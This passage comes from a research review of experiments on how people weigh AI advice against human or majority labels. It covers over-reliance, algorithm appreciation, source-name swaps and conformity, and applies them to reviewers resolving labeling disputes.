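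Guo and colleagues applied their split to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations hadn't improved people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Their main calculation assumes people could know which source was better on each question, which overstates this kind of loss, though they report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

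It is worth calculating the best possible score before judging the reviewers. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the model was so much better than the people that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Participants therefore had little chance to show skill at choosing between the model's answers and the human ones.

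### What each kind of experiment can show

These measures describe what a reviewer did, but finding out why requires an experiment. If a person gives little weight to advice from an AI that is as accurate as she is, the cause could be distrust or overconfidence. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, argues that much of the best-known research can't distinguish the two, because it measured how far people moved toward an algorithm without measuring how far they would have moved toward other people. People tend to think they are better than average, they know their own reasoning better than an adviser's, and their first answer acts as an anchor. All three would reduce the weight they give to advice from any source.

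To test whether distrust of AI explains why people give its advice little weight, researchers usually present identical advice as coming from an AI or from humans. If people give the advice a weight of 0.3 in both cases, distrust of AI doesn't explain the low weight. If they give it 0.3 when it is attributed to an AI and 0.5 when it is attributed to humans, distrust probably does. Vodrahalli and colleagues built their advice from the average answers of about 50 people and told one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from humans. They told both groups that the source was 80 percent accurate, so a calibrated person would have treated the two sources alike.

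The name given to the human source needs care because, as Bogert notes, people use advice more when they believe it comes from more people. Comparing "an AI" with "another person" is a different test from comparing it with "three labelers", and the second is closer to the reviewer's choice. Because neither source is actually better, the design also can't show whether people would notice if one were. When the "AI" advice is really an average of human answers, it contains human mistakes, while a real model may make mistakes that seem stranger to people.

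To test whether people rely more on more accurate sources, researchers have to use sources that actually differ in accuracy, as Desmond and colleagues did with their two classifiers. Participants also need some way to discover the difference, such as seeing the right answer after each item. If researchers change only the stated accuracy, the experiment tests whether participants believe the figure. And if a 90 percent accurate AI is compared with 70 percent accurate labelers, a preference for the AI could come from its accuracy or its name. To separate the two, researchers need four groups, one for each combination of name and accuracy.

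Neither design requires people to choose between an AI and a majority. Showing them conflicting labels from the two does, but the choice alone is hard to interpret. A reviewer who sides with the AI might trust it, distrust the labelers, or have read the message and found that the AI's label fits better.

Swapping the sources' names can separate a reviewer's reading of the message from her opinion of the sources. For each disputed item, half of the reviewers see the true names on the AI label and the majority label, and the other half see the names swapped. If 65 percent choose a label when it carries the AI's name and 55 percent choose the same label when it carries the labelers' name, the name changes the result by 10 percentage points on that item. Because the swap gives reviewers false information, it belongs in a separate test and not in a live review. To find out whether the 10 points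 come from liking the AI or disliking the labelers, the evaluator could add groups who see only one source's name.

### Asking people how much they trust a source

Asking reviewers which source they trust is much easier than measuring which one they follow, but the two are only loosely related. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness, alongside measures of behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI advice, people who reported relying more on the AI did follow it more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

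Even a stronger correlation between reported trust and how often people follow the AI wouldn't show that their trust is calibrated. If people who reported high trust followed the AI more often whether its labels were right or wrong, the survey would predict their behavior very well but wouldn't show whether they could spot the AI's mistakes.

Henrique and Santos instead openly use reliance as a stand-in for trust, because there is no definite way to measure what someone privately believes about a teammate. That is reasonable for measuring lost reward, but it would mislead an evaluator who wants to know why a reviewer follows the AI, since the reviewer may just be short of time.

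A survey question is more useful if the evaluator can check the answer against a number, such as "Out of 100 disputed items, on how many do you expect the AI to be right?" Reviewer B might correctly answer 60 without having learned that the AI is much better on transfers than on cards, so the evaluator should also ask about each separately. If she answers 60 percent for both, she hasn't learned the difference, which would explain her choices.

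## Experiments in which people see both sources

Brachman and colleagues at IBM ran the experiment closest to a reviewer's job. In *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022), 144 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, resolved conflicts between labelers. The researchers envisioned a system in which an AI would help find cases where the majority label is wrong, and a person could settle a group of conflicts with one decision. They call these group decisions automation.

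The study's abstract reports three findings, without figures. Automation increased participants' accuracy per unit of time. Participants used it about equally whether it applied labels chosen by the labelers or by the AI. Showing them both sources' labels "may reduce inappropriate reliance on automation". These findings concern the group decisions, so we can't tell from them how often people sided with the AI on a single disputed item.

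Accuracy per unit of time can rise while accuracy falls. A reviewer who gets 80 of 100 items right in 20 minutes gets 4 right per minute. If group decisions let her finish in 10 minutes with 70 right, she gets 7 right per minute, but 10 more labels are wrong. That may be worthwhile for training data that a company needs tomorrow but not for test data.

Accepting labels in groups also makes a wrong label easier to miss. Suppose a reviewer can accept 20 labels with one click, and 2 of them are wrong. If she reads 5 of them first, she has only a 45 percent chance of seeing either mistake. The IBM group had studied this kind of labeling a year earlier, in *AI-Assisted Human Labeling* (2021). Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 156 people use an AI-assisted system in which one action could label many items, and looked at whether people relied on it too much. One remedy they explored was telling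 people how important their decisions were. The study examined help from an AI but did not test what people do when an AI and a majority disagree.

### What equal use can hide

The similar use of automation doesn't show that participants trusted the labelers and the AI equally, or that they would have been right to do so.

Suppose two reviewers face the same 100 disputed items, sorted into ten groups of ten. Each item has two possible labels, and the majority label is right on 70 items and the AI label on the other 30. One reviewer has a button that applies the majority label to a whole group, and the other has one that applies the AI label. Each presses it for six groups. If those groups are typical, the first reviewer labels 42 of the 60 items correctly and the second labels 18 correctly. They used their buttons equally often, but the second reviewer relied on the AI label far too much.

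If the two sources had been right equally often, equal use would at least have matched their relative accuracy. But both reviewers might still be pressing the button too often, or for the wrong groups. We'd also expect equal use from people who press the button to save time and don't much care where the labels come from.

The finding about showing both sources is the most promising for reviewers, because disagreement shows which items deserve a closer look. But people who repeatedly see conflicting labels might also trust a source less overall, even on items it labels correctly.

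### One AI label and one worker's label

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how seeing another person's label affects people's reliance on an AI. They ran three preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, in which participants read movie reviews of 280 to 300 words and decided whether each was positive or negative. Participants saw the AI label before giving any answer, as someone reviewing labels does. Unlike the disagreements this report covers, the human label came from one worker instead of a majority, and the two labels often agreed.

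The AI, a classifier built on the older language model RoBERTa, labeled 15 of the 20 movie reviews correctly. The gold labels came from the reviewers' own star ratings, so neither the AI nor the participants could have influenced them.

The first experiment had 428 participants in four groups. One group saw only the AI label. The others also saw a label from another worker, who had judged the same movie reviews in a pilot study without seeing the AI's answers. Lu and colleagues chose these workers by how often they had agreed with the AI, which was about 77, 50 or 30 percent of the time.

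In all three groups that saw a worker's label, over-reliance on the AI fell and under-reliance rose. Both changes were largest where the workers disagreed with the AI most often. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

In the group whose workers mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The net effect was still slightly more mistakes, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 movie reviews, a person avoids about 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 mistakes by following the AI less when it is wrong, and makes about 15 × 0.06 = 0.9 new ones by following it less when it is right. If both changes stayed at these sizes, seeing the worker's label would help only with an AI that is right less than about 66 percent of the time.

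### Did the disagreements deserve that much weight?

Lu and colleagues' figures imply that the low-agreement workers labeled only about 42 percent of the 20 movie reviews correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. These workers agreed with the AI on 31 percent of the 15 reviews it got right and disagreed on 73 percent of the 5 it got wrong. Because there were only two possible labels, a worker who disagreed with a wrong AI label was right. The workers were therefore right on about 4.65 + 3.65 = 8.3 reviews.

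| Second label from | Worker right | AI right when the two differed | Chose the AI label when it was right | Chose the AI label when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 87% | 79% |
| High-agreement workers | 72% | 57% | 67% | 55% |
| Medium-agreement workers | 52% | 73% | 72% | 59% |
| Low-agreement workers | 42% | 74% | 73% | 49% |

The last two columns give the chance that a typical participant chose the AI label on a typical movie review, calculated from the researchers' regression models. In the lower three rows, these columns cover only reviews on which the worker disagreed with the AI.

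Participants relied on the AI less when a worker disagreed with it, and the drop was roughly the same whether the worker was right 42 percent or 72 percent of the time, so they don't seem to have given the better workers much more weight. They had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, since they followed it less in those cases, but not enough to make up for the workers' bad advice. By these estimates, participants got about 64 percent of the disputed movie reviews right with the medium-agreement workers and 67 percent with the low-agreement ones, compared with 73 and 74 percent if they had always sided with the AI. With the high-agreement workers, they did about as well as they would have by always siding with the AI. These figures are rough because the disputed movie reviews may not have been typical.

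The workers' quality was hard for participants to judge. Each label came from one of three workers picked at random, and frequent disagreement shows only that at least one of the two sources is unreliable. Participants would have had to read the movie reviews fairly carefully to find out which one.

Most participants probably didn't read all 20 movie reviews. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, which would have required reading about 2,000 words a minute. People who skim have little except the labels to go on. Lu and colleagues think that participants may have used the level of agreement as a quick sign of how good the AI was, without working out who was right on each item. They also argue that paid labelers work this fast. That may be true, but a reviewer whose job is to settle disputes over messages that are often a single sentence could easily read every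 one.

Oddly, agreement also didn't make people follow the AI more. When the AI was wrong and the worker agreed with it, people followed it less than they did with no second label. Perhaps the second label made some of them read more closely. Participants spent longer on each movie review in the groups where the workers often disagreed with the AI. In the low-agreement group, they were more confident in their correct answers than people who saw only the AI label.

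### Calling the second source an AI

Participants might have taken the workers' labels seriously because they came from people. To test this, Lu and colleagues showed 516 new participants the same movie reviews and AI labels. One group again saw nothing else. The other four also saw labels from either the high-agreement or the low-agreement workers. The researchers truthfully told two of these groups that the additional labels came from another crowd worker, and told the other two that they came from another AI model, trained with a different algorithm.

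Under-reliance rose in all four groups. Over-reliance fell in every group except the one whose supposed second AI mostly agreed with the first. This time, accuracy fell significantly in that group and in the group that saw labels from a worker who mostly disagreed with the AI.

The stated source made no significant difference to any of these measures. This helps answer the reviewer's question because half the participants were choosing between an AI and a person, and the other half between two AIs. If people strongly preferred human judgment, they should have favored the first AI less when the other source was "another crowd worker" than when it was "another AI model", and a strong preference for AI should have had the opposite effect.

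This failure to find a difference is more convincing than most. Each participant made 20 decisions, but the researchers' main tests treated every decision as separate. That tends to make chance differences between groups look significant, yet the tests still showed no effect of the source. The effects that the researchers did find call for caution for the same reason, although regression models that allow for differences between participants gave consistent results.

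But the experiment tested only the effect of the second source's name. The answers attributed to a second AI contained human workers' mistakes. A real second model would probably share more of the first one's mistakes, so participants would see fewer disagreements to warn them of an error. The human source was one anonymous crowd worker, and participants might respond quite differently to a majority of trained labelers.

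### Letting people ask for the second label

The problem in both experiments was that the second label often contradicted the AI when the AI was right. It would be better to show the second label only where the AI is wrong, but nobody knows in advance which items those are. The third experiment therefore let some of its 336 participants decide when to see a worker's label in addition to the AI label, by clicking a button. The rest saw only the AI label.

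Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant. About two-thirds of them never pressed it.

Those who did ask for a second label weren't good at judging when they needed one. In the high-agreement group, they asked for one on 51 percent of the movie reviews that the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right. Since the AI was usually right, about 73 percent of their requests were for reviews it had labeled correctly.

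Lu and colleagues then matched each person who had asked at least once with a similar person who had never had the option. For the 31 people in the high-agreement group, over-reliance was 47 percent, against 61 percent for their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73 percent, against 69 percent for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. For the 44 people in the low-agreement group, over-reliance was also lower than for their matches, but under-reliance was higher.

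This is the most hopeful result of the three experiments, but it has the weakest support. The researchers did this analysis after seeing that many participants never asked for another opinion. They matched participants on age, education, a short reasoning test and similar traits, but people who ask for another opinion may differ from others in ways that surveys miss. They may be more careful, in which case they would have followed a wrong AI less often even without the button.

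The results suggest that the quality of the second source matters at least as much as who controls it. Lu and colleagues propose showing the majority label of several people instead of one person's label. Their pilot workers were right 64 percent of the time on average. If such workers made independent errors, a majority of three would be right about 71 percent of the time, close to the AI's 75 percent. Disagreements with the AI would then be worth more attention, and participants might also give a majority more weight.

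### The pull of a majority

Majorities can persuade people even when they are obviously wrong. In Asch's classic experiment, people answered a simple visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with it on 37 percent of trials. It is an open question whether an AI's contrary opinion can influence a reviewer as much as a majority does.

Penn State's undated announcement *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers* describes an experiment that set AI ratings against crowd opinion. The researchers showed 353 people screenshots of a website that rated photos for business profiles. Each person saw a rating from an expert, either human or AI, and feedback from the site's other users. The researchers simulated the AI by making up the screenshots.

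The AI expert influenced people's opinions of the photo about as much as the human expert did. Both had much less influence when their opinion was negative and the crowd's was positive. So people seem to have sided with the crowd because it was a crowd and its opinion was positive, not because they distrusted AI.

Whether a profile photo makes a good impression depends on what people think of it, so the opinions of many users are good evidence, arguably better than an expert's. That makes it hard to call this over-reliance on the crowd. In a dispute about whether a bank customer wants a refund, however, the right answer depends on what that customer meant. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much influence the expert lost.

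Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured more precisely how much a majority sways people, though all their advisers were AIs. Participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site each made 50 predictions. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For advice, they received one, three or five AI answers, each with a short explanation.

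The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but not the same 35, so the advisers on a panel sometimes disagreed.

The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer. The second column gives the chance that the majority was right if the trees made independent errors, calculated by multiplying odds as in the earlier example with three labelers.

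| Panel's vote | Majority right, if errors are independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People rightly paid a lot of attention to the vote, but they also seem to have reacted to the mere presence of dissent. If errors are independent, a vote of 4 to 1 is as strong as one of 3 to 0, because the dissenter cancels out one of the four. Yet in all three tasks people switched less often for 4 to 1 than for 3 to 0, and they switched less often for 3 to 2 than for 2 to 1. These comparisons are between different groups of about 30 people each, so some of the difference may be chance. Dissent can also be a sign that a case is hard, which would justify some extra caution.

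Larger panels of AIs didn't consistently help people make better predictions. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one on income (73.7 percent against 70.6) and dating, but not on reoffending. With five AIs, they did no better than with one on any of the tasks. When the five split 3 to 2, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and on two of the three tasks they became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants said that disagreement among the AIs had confused them.

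Participants whose first answer was right were much less likely to keep it when all three AIs gave the wrong answer than when only two did. When all three were wrong, participants kept their answer 21 percent of the time on income, 42 percent on reoffending and 32 percent on dating. When two were wrong, they kept it 60, 75 and 65 percent of the time.

The unanimous panels also deserved less trust than three independent votes would have. Participants were right 64 percent of the time before seeing any advice. If everyone's errors were independent, a unanimous panel of three that contradicted a participant should have been right about 88 percent of the time. On the income task, participants switched in 84 percent of these cases, kept their answer in 16 percent, and ended up right in 57 percent. The panel was right whenever a participant switched to a right answer or kept a wrong one, so it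 was right in at most 57 + 16 = 73 percent of the cases. The trees had all learned from the same 500 examples, so it isn't surprising that their mistakes overlapped.

Some participants reasoned about the panel by counting votes, while others described something more like social pressure. One group of 88 people saw the three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style, which might be expected to add to the pressure. On average, this had no significant effect on how often the participants switched or how accurate they were. But they knew they were dealing with AIs, so the result doesn't show whether three actual people would have been harder to resist.

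## Experiments that give the same advice under different names

A reviewer who sides with the AI label may be responding to the label itself or to the fact that an AI proposed it. The experiments that showed people both sources could seldom separate these two reasons, because the sources often gave different answers. Other researchers have separated them with the method described earlier, giving people the same advice under either an AI's name or a human's.

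Most of these experiments study advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how a reviewer chooses between two labels. People followed advice more when it was attributed to an AI in some experiments, less in others, and about equally in a few.

### Four tasks and two names

In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, with over 1,100 crowdworkers in all. The main part had 436 participants in the US, who each did one of four tasks: deciding which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described in census data earned at least $50,000 a year. For each of 32 items, participants placed a slider between two labels, saw the advice, and could then adjust the slider.

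The researchers simulated the AI. The advice was the average answer of about 50 people, and every participant heard that its source was 80 percent accurate. To vary the advice and make it less accurate, the researchers shifted about half of the answers by a fifth of the slider's width, either toward the right answer or away from it. The resulting advice was right on 73 to 81 percent of items, depending on the task. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that a source was better or worse than they had assumed.

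| Task | Source most participants thought better | Activation rate, "AI" | Activation rate, "human" | Accuracy gain, "AI" | Accuracy gain, "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | AI (67%) | 52.3% | 46.0% | 11.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Cities | AI (62%) | 54.5% | 48.2% | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Census | AI (66%) | 47.5% | 41.8% | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Sarcasm | Humans (80%) | 34.0% | 39.8% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

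The name changed the activation rate by about 6 percentage points in every task, or roughly two answers in a set of 32. On the paintings, the same advice improved people's accuracy by almost 5 points more under the AI's name than under the human name. With sarcasm, people changed more answers under the human name, but their accuracy improved no more than under the AI's name. Vodrahalli and colleagues explain that the advice was wrong on more of the sarcasm items, so some of the extra changes made answers worse.

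The sarcasm task most resembles a text-labeling project, because people read short messages and judged what the writers meant. It was also the only task in which people followed advice more when it was attributed to humans than to an AI. A reviewer of customer messages might therefore favor the labelers, even if the same person would favor an AI when identifying paintings.

### Whether to move, and how far

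Vodrahalli and colleagues explain these results with a two-stage model. In the first stage, activation, a person decides whether to use the advice at all. In the second, integration, the person decides how far to move toward it. The name clearly affected only the first stage.

The finding about the second stage is less secure, because the people who changed their answers under one name may differ from those who did so under the other. If some doubtful people made small changes only because the advice carried the AI's name, those changes could hide larger ones by everyone else.

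A reviewer who picks a label from a list can't move partway, so only something like the first stage applies to her. But we shouldn't expect her choices to shift by the full 6 points. In the experiment, moving the slider by 3.5 percent of its length counted as a change, and many small moves would leave a person on the same side of the middle, so the name may have had a smaller effect on which label people finally favored.

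Many participants apparently didn't fully accept that both sources were 80 percent accurate, which would explain why the name mattered. After the task, each participant said whether an AI or the average person would do better at it. People used advice more often when it came from the source they thought was better. In the researchers' regression model, someone who would otherwise change half of their answers would change about 56 percent if their belief in the source were stronger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between participants. Once the model accounted for this belief, the name itself had no clear effect on whether people changed their answers. Belief also had no measurable effect on how far people moved.

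People's confidence in their first answers mattered more. In the same model, a person one standard deviation more confident than average would change about 36 percent of answers instead of half.

Participants stated their beliefs after finishing the task, so the task could have shaped those beliefs. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked this by asking a smaller group both before and after, and found no systematic shift. They also repeated the art and sarcasm tasks in the UK and Asia, with roughly 200 people in each. Belief predicted activation about as well in the UK as in the US, but the estimate for Asia was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. In the US art task, belief stopped predicting activation when the researchers described the advice as 65 percent accurate, and the estimate changed direction when they described it as 95 percent accurate. Beliefs about who does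 a task better could plausibly explain the differences between tasks, but they don't reliably predict what a given person will do.

### Thirty-seven dermatologists

The same researchers used the design with 37 dermatologists, who looked at photographs of skin lesions and decided whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample for testing. This time the advice came from a real image classifier, which was right on 83.3 percent of the lesions. Some doctors saw the advice labeled as coming from an AI, and the rest saw it labeled as coming from a human.

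The activation rates were nearly identical, at 29.7 percent under the AI's name and 29.8 percent under the human's. Accuracy rose by a little over 6 points in both groups, from about 68 percent to 74. The advice was much more accurate than the doctors were on their own, so they probably should have used it more under either name. Doctors with more years of practice were less likely to change an answer.

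This could mean that experts judge advice by its content, but with fewer than 40 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a 6-point difference like the one among crowdworkers. The researchers add that doctors normally get human advice from colleagues they know, while these doctors knew nothing about the supposed human. A reviewer often does know the labelers, and may remember that one of them always confuses refunds with chargebacks.

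### Counting people in photographs

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a crowd. A crowd's advice is closer to a majority label than one unnamed person's advice is. They ran three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 workers on Mechanical Turk. Participants guessed how many people were in each of ten photographs, which showed from 15 to 5,000 people. Half of the photographs were easy, each an enlarged corner of a hard one.

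After their first guess, participants saw a number attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. Neither the algorithm nor the crowd existed. In the first two experiments, the number was always the correct count.

In the first experiment, each of 530 people saw only one of the names. They gave the algorithm about 11 percentage points more weight than the crowd on easy photographs, and the difference was 3.6 points larger on hard ones. In the second, 514 people saw both names on different photographs. The difference fell to about 3 points on easy photographs, which could have been chance, and was about 6.5 points on hard ones. The increase from easy to hard photographs was between 3.5 and 4 points in all three experiments, which is consistent but not big. For a participant whose first guess was 1,000 people too low, it means moving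 the guess about 40 people further.

Disputed items tend to be hard, so a similar effect among reviewers would push them toward the AI label on the items they review. This would help if the AI's advantage over the labelers also grew on hard items, but in the earlier worked example, the AI's accuracy dropped enough on split votes to make the labelers the better choice.

Most people would expect a program to beat human guesswork at counting a crowd of thousands, but it is less clear that they would expect the same for deciding what a bank customer meant. Bogert and colleagues suggest that people may feel less comfortable relying on algorithms for tasks that need subjective judgment. They also report that earlier research on task difficulty had found either no effect or the reverse of their result.

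Their third experiment made half of the advice wrong by doubling the correct count. People gave the crowd's wrong advice about 11 points less weight than its correct advice, and the algorithm's more than 14 points less. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalize an algorithm more for bad advice. But people gave the algorithm's advice more weight to begin with. By the study's estimates, its wrong advice still got about 6 points more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs, and nearly 10 points more on hard ones. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the drop would wrongly conclude that people relied less on the algorithm's wrong advice than on the crowd's.

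The estimates also suggest that people gave correct advice more weight than wrong advice on easy photographs but not on hard ones. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows about 40 people will notice that advice of 80 is wrong. For a stadium crowd, 2,000 and 4,000 may look equally reasonable, so people have little besides the source's name to help them judge the advice.

### Where algorithm appreciation held, and where it weakened

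Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" in *Algorithm appreciation* and tested the effect on questions that seem much less suitable for a computer. Most of the "algorithms" in their experiments were simulated too, and the advice was usually an average of earlier participants' answers. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| What people estimated | Human source named | Weight, human | Weight, algorithm |
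|---|---|---|---|
| A man's body weight, from a photograph | The average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Where a song would rank on a pop chart | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How well one person would like another on a date | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same man's body weight | One participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A person's age | One participant | 0.24 | 0.34 |

So the preference extended beyond objective questions that can be answered by calculation. Logg and colleagues showed 119 specialist researchers the materials for the dating experiment and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight, but people gave the algorithm's advice 11 or 12 points more. Someone running a review should probably be wary of her own guess about which kind of advice her reviewers favor.

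In the first three experiments, the advice labeled as human was attributed to dozens or hundreds of people, so these experiments are relevant to a majority label. But all five questions had numerical answers. People may think algorithms are good at combining numbers, even if they would hesitate to let one interpret a sentence.

People also preferred the algorithm when they had to choose a source. In one experiment, 39 of 52 people asked for the algorithm's advice instead of another participant's. In another, people chose whose estimate of the number of airline passengers leaving each US state would determine their bonus pay. In one group, 88 percent chose the algorithm over another participant, and in a second group, 66 percent chose it over themselves. The researchers had described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by experienced analysts and had not praised the other participant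 in this way, so these percentages don't reflect the name alone. Both groups read the same description of the algorithm, so the lower figure shows that people were more reluctant to pass over their own estimate than another participant's. A reviewer who has already made up her mind about a message is in a similar position to the second group.

Experience weakened the preference much more. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 online workers and 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups again estimated a man's weight, and they also forecast events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online workers relied more on the algorithm's advice than on people's, as before, while the professionals relied little on either. The two groups forecast about equally well with human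 advice, but the online workers did better with the algorithm's advice because the professionals mostly ignored it.

Reviewers are often chosen for their experience, so they may resemble the professionals more than the online workers. If so, the main danger is that they will dismiss both the AI and the labelers and rely on their own reading. But the two groups also differed in age, sex and much else (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so we can't be sure experience was the cause.

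People can rely on an algorithm more than on a person and still rely on it too little. In the experiment about a person's age, one group heard that the algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people, and the other heard that the advice came from one person picked at random from the 314. By the reasoning given earlier, the best weights were about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they favored the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

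### When the advice is wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the advice was good, so people were more accurate when it came under the name they found more persuasive. But a reviewer of disputed labels will see a lot of wrong advice.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowdworkers classified images, a task so simple that people could do it perfectly without help. The workers saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI, that were sometimes plainly wrong. Substantial percentages of workers followed the wrong recommendations.

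The usual explanations for over-reliance are that people think the AI knows better or want to save effort. Neither fits well when people can see the right answer at a glance. Liel and Zalmanson propose that people also feel social pressure to agree with a system whose use seems official, much as people in Asch's experiments felt pressure from a unanimous group. They asked participants how uncomfortable it felt to disagree with the AI, and this discomfort explained part of the conformity. People conformed less when they thought their decisions would have serious real-life consequences.

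Crowdworkers have a particular reason for such discomfort, because a client who disagrees with their answer may refuse to pay. If the client's AI recommended the wrong label, accepting it may seem safer than correcting it. The same could be true for a paid reviewer who suspects that her manager chose the AI and wants it to succeed.

In a short earlier paper, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) gave workers on Mechanical Turk misleading advice on simple visual judgments, presented as either the result of an AI's calculations or the opinion of a crowd. The advice attributed to the AI was strongly persuasive, even compared with the advice attributed to the crowd. Liel and Zalmanson call these results initial, so they are thin evidence for a general rule, but they point in the same direction as the photograph-counting experiment, in which people also gave more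 weight to the algorithm's wrong advice.

### Harsh grades and generous grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested professionals instead of crowdworkers, on a task close to their own job. They asked each of 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10 on one student exercise in the teacher's own subject. Half read that a colleague had given the grade, and half read that an algorithmic grading system had. In fact, the researchers had chosen the grade themselves, and had checked that ChatGPT-4o makes similar mistakes.

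The grade was always wrong, but teachers could easily work out the right one from a checklist that marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the grade was too generous. Each teacher then gave a final grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

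| Error in the suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers who saw a harsh grade ended up further from the fair grade if they thought an algorithm had given the harsh one. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22 percent, or 0.30 points, using a regression that adjusts for teachers' subjects, experience and other traits. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 percent. For generous grades, the name made no significant difference. That estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be as large as it was for harsh grades, but a separate test found that the algorithm's name mattered more when the grade was harsh.

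The name mattered less than the suggestion. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. The best group was still 1.38 points away on average, so it removed only about half of the error. Teachers also corrected less of the error when the suggested grade was too generous, whichever name it had. Even if an evaluator eliminated the extra deference to AI, reviewers would still let many wrong suggestions stand.

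Teachers deferred to the algorithm despite their low opinion of it. They rated whoever had given the grade on ability, fairness, good intentions and responsibility, and on whether the reasoning was clear to them. The algorithm got worse ratings than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous. On average, teachers were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. In an interview in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou called this gap between what teachers said and what they did the most surprising finding, and said that distrust hadn't made them more vigilant.

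The study's explanation is that a harsh grade makes an algorithm look competent. A statistical analysis attributed more than half of the extra deference to teachers' views of the algorithm's ability and responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings. If teachers thought the algorithm less able than the colleague even when it graded harshly, they can't have let its grade stand because they thought it more able. Harshness did narrow the algorithm's disadvantage in the ratings. But teachers gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit that choice. Goulas and colleagues treat this part of their results as suggestive.

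We don't know whether strictness has the same effect on labels, but it easily could. A moderator may hesitate to overrule an AI that calls a message toxic, for fear of letting something harmful through, and feel freer to overrule one that calls it harmless. The overall rate at which people follow the AI could then look calibrated even though they rely too much on one label and too little on another. Combining the harsh and generous cases in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* would have hidden most of the effect.

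The extra deference seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, had advanced degrees or felt confident with technology. But the estimates for different groups overlapped, and each teacher graded only one exercise, so it would be a mistake to choose reviewers on this basis.

### Text that people trusted more under a human name

Other studies have found the opposite, with people trusting advice more when it is labeled as human. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without medical training read answers to health questions and rated how much they trusted each one. Health professionals had written some of the answers, and the language model GPT-4o had written the rest. A label above each answer identified it as human-authored or AI-generated, and half of the labels were false. Participants gave answers labeled as human-authored an average trust rating of 3.80 out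 of 5, compared with 3.67 for those labeled as AI-generated.

The text affected trust more than the description did. Averaged across descriptions, people rated GPT-4o's answers 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62. GPT-4o's answers scored higher even when both were described honestly (3.78 against 3.67). People preferred GPT-4o's text but trusted it slightly less when it was described as an AI's. A comparison of only the honestly described answers would miss this and suggest that people trust AI more.

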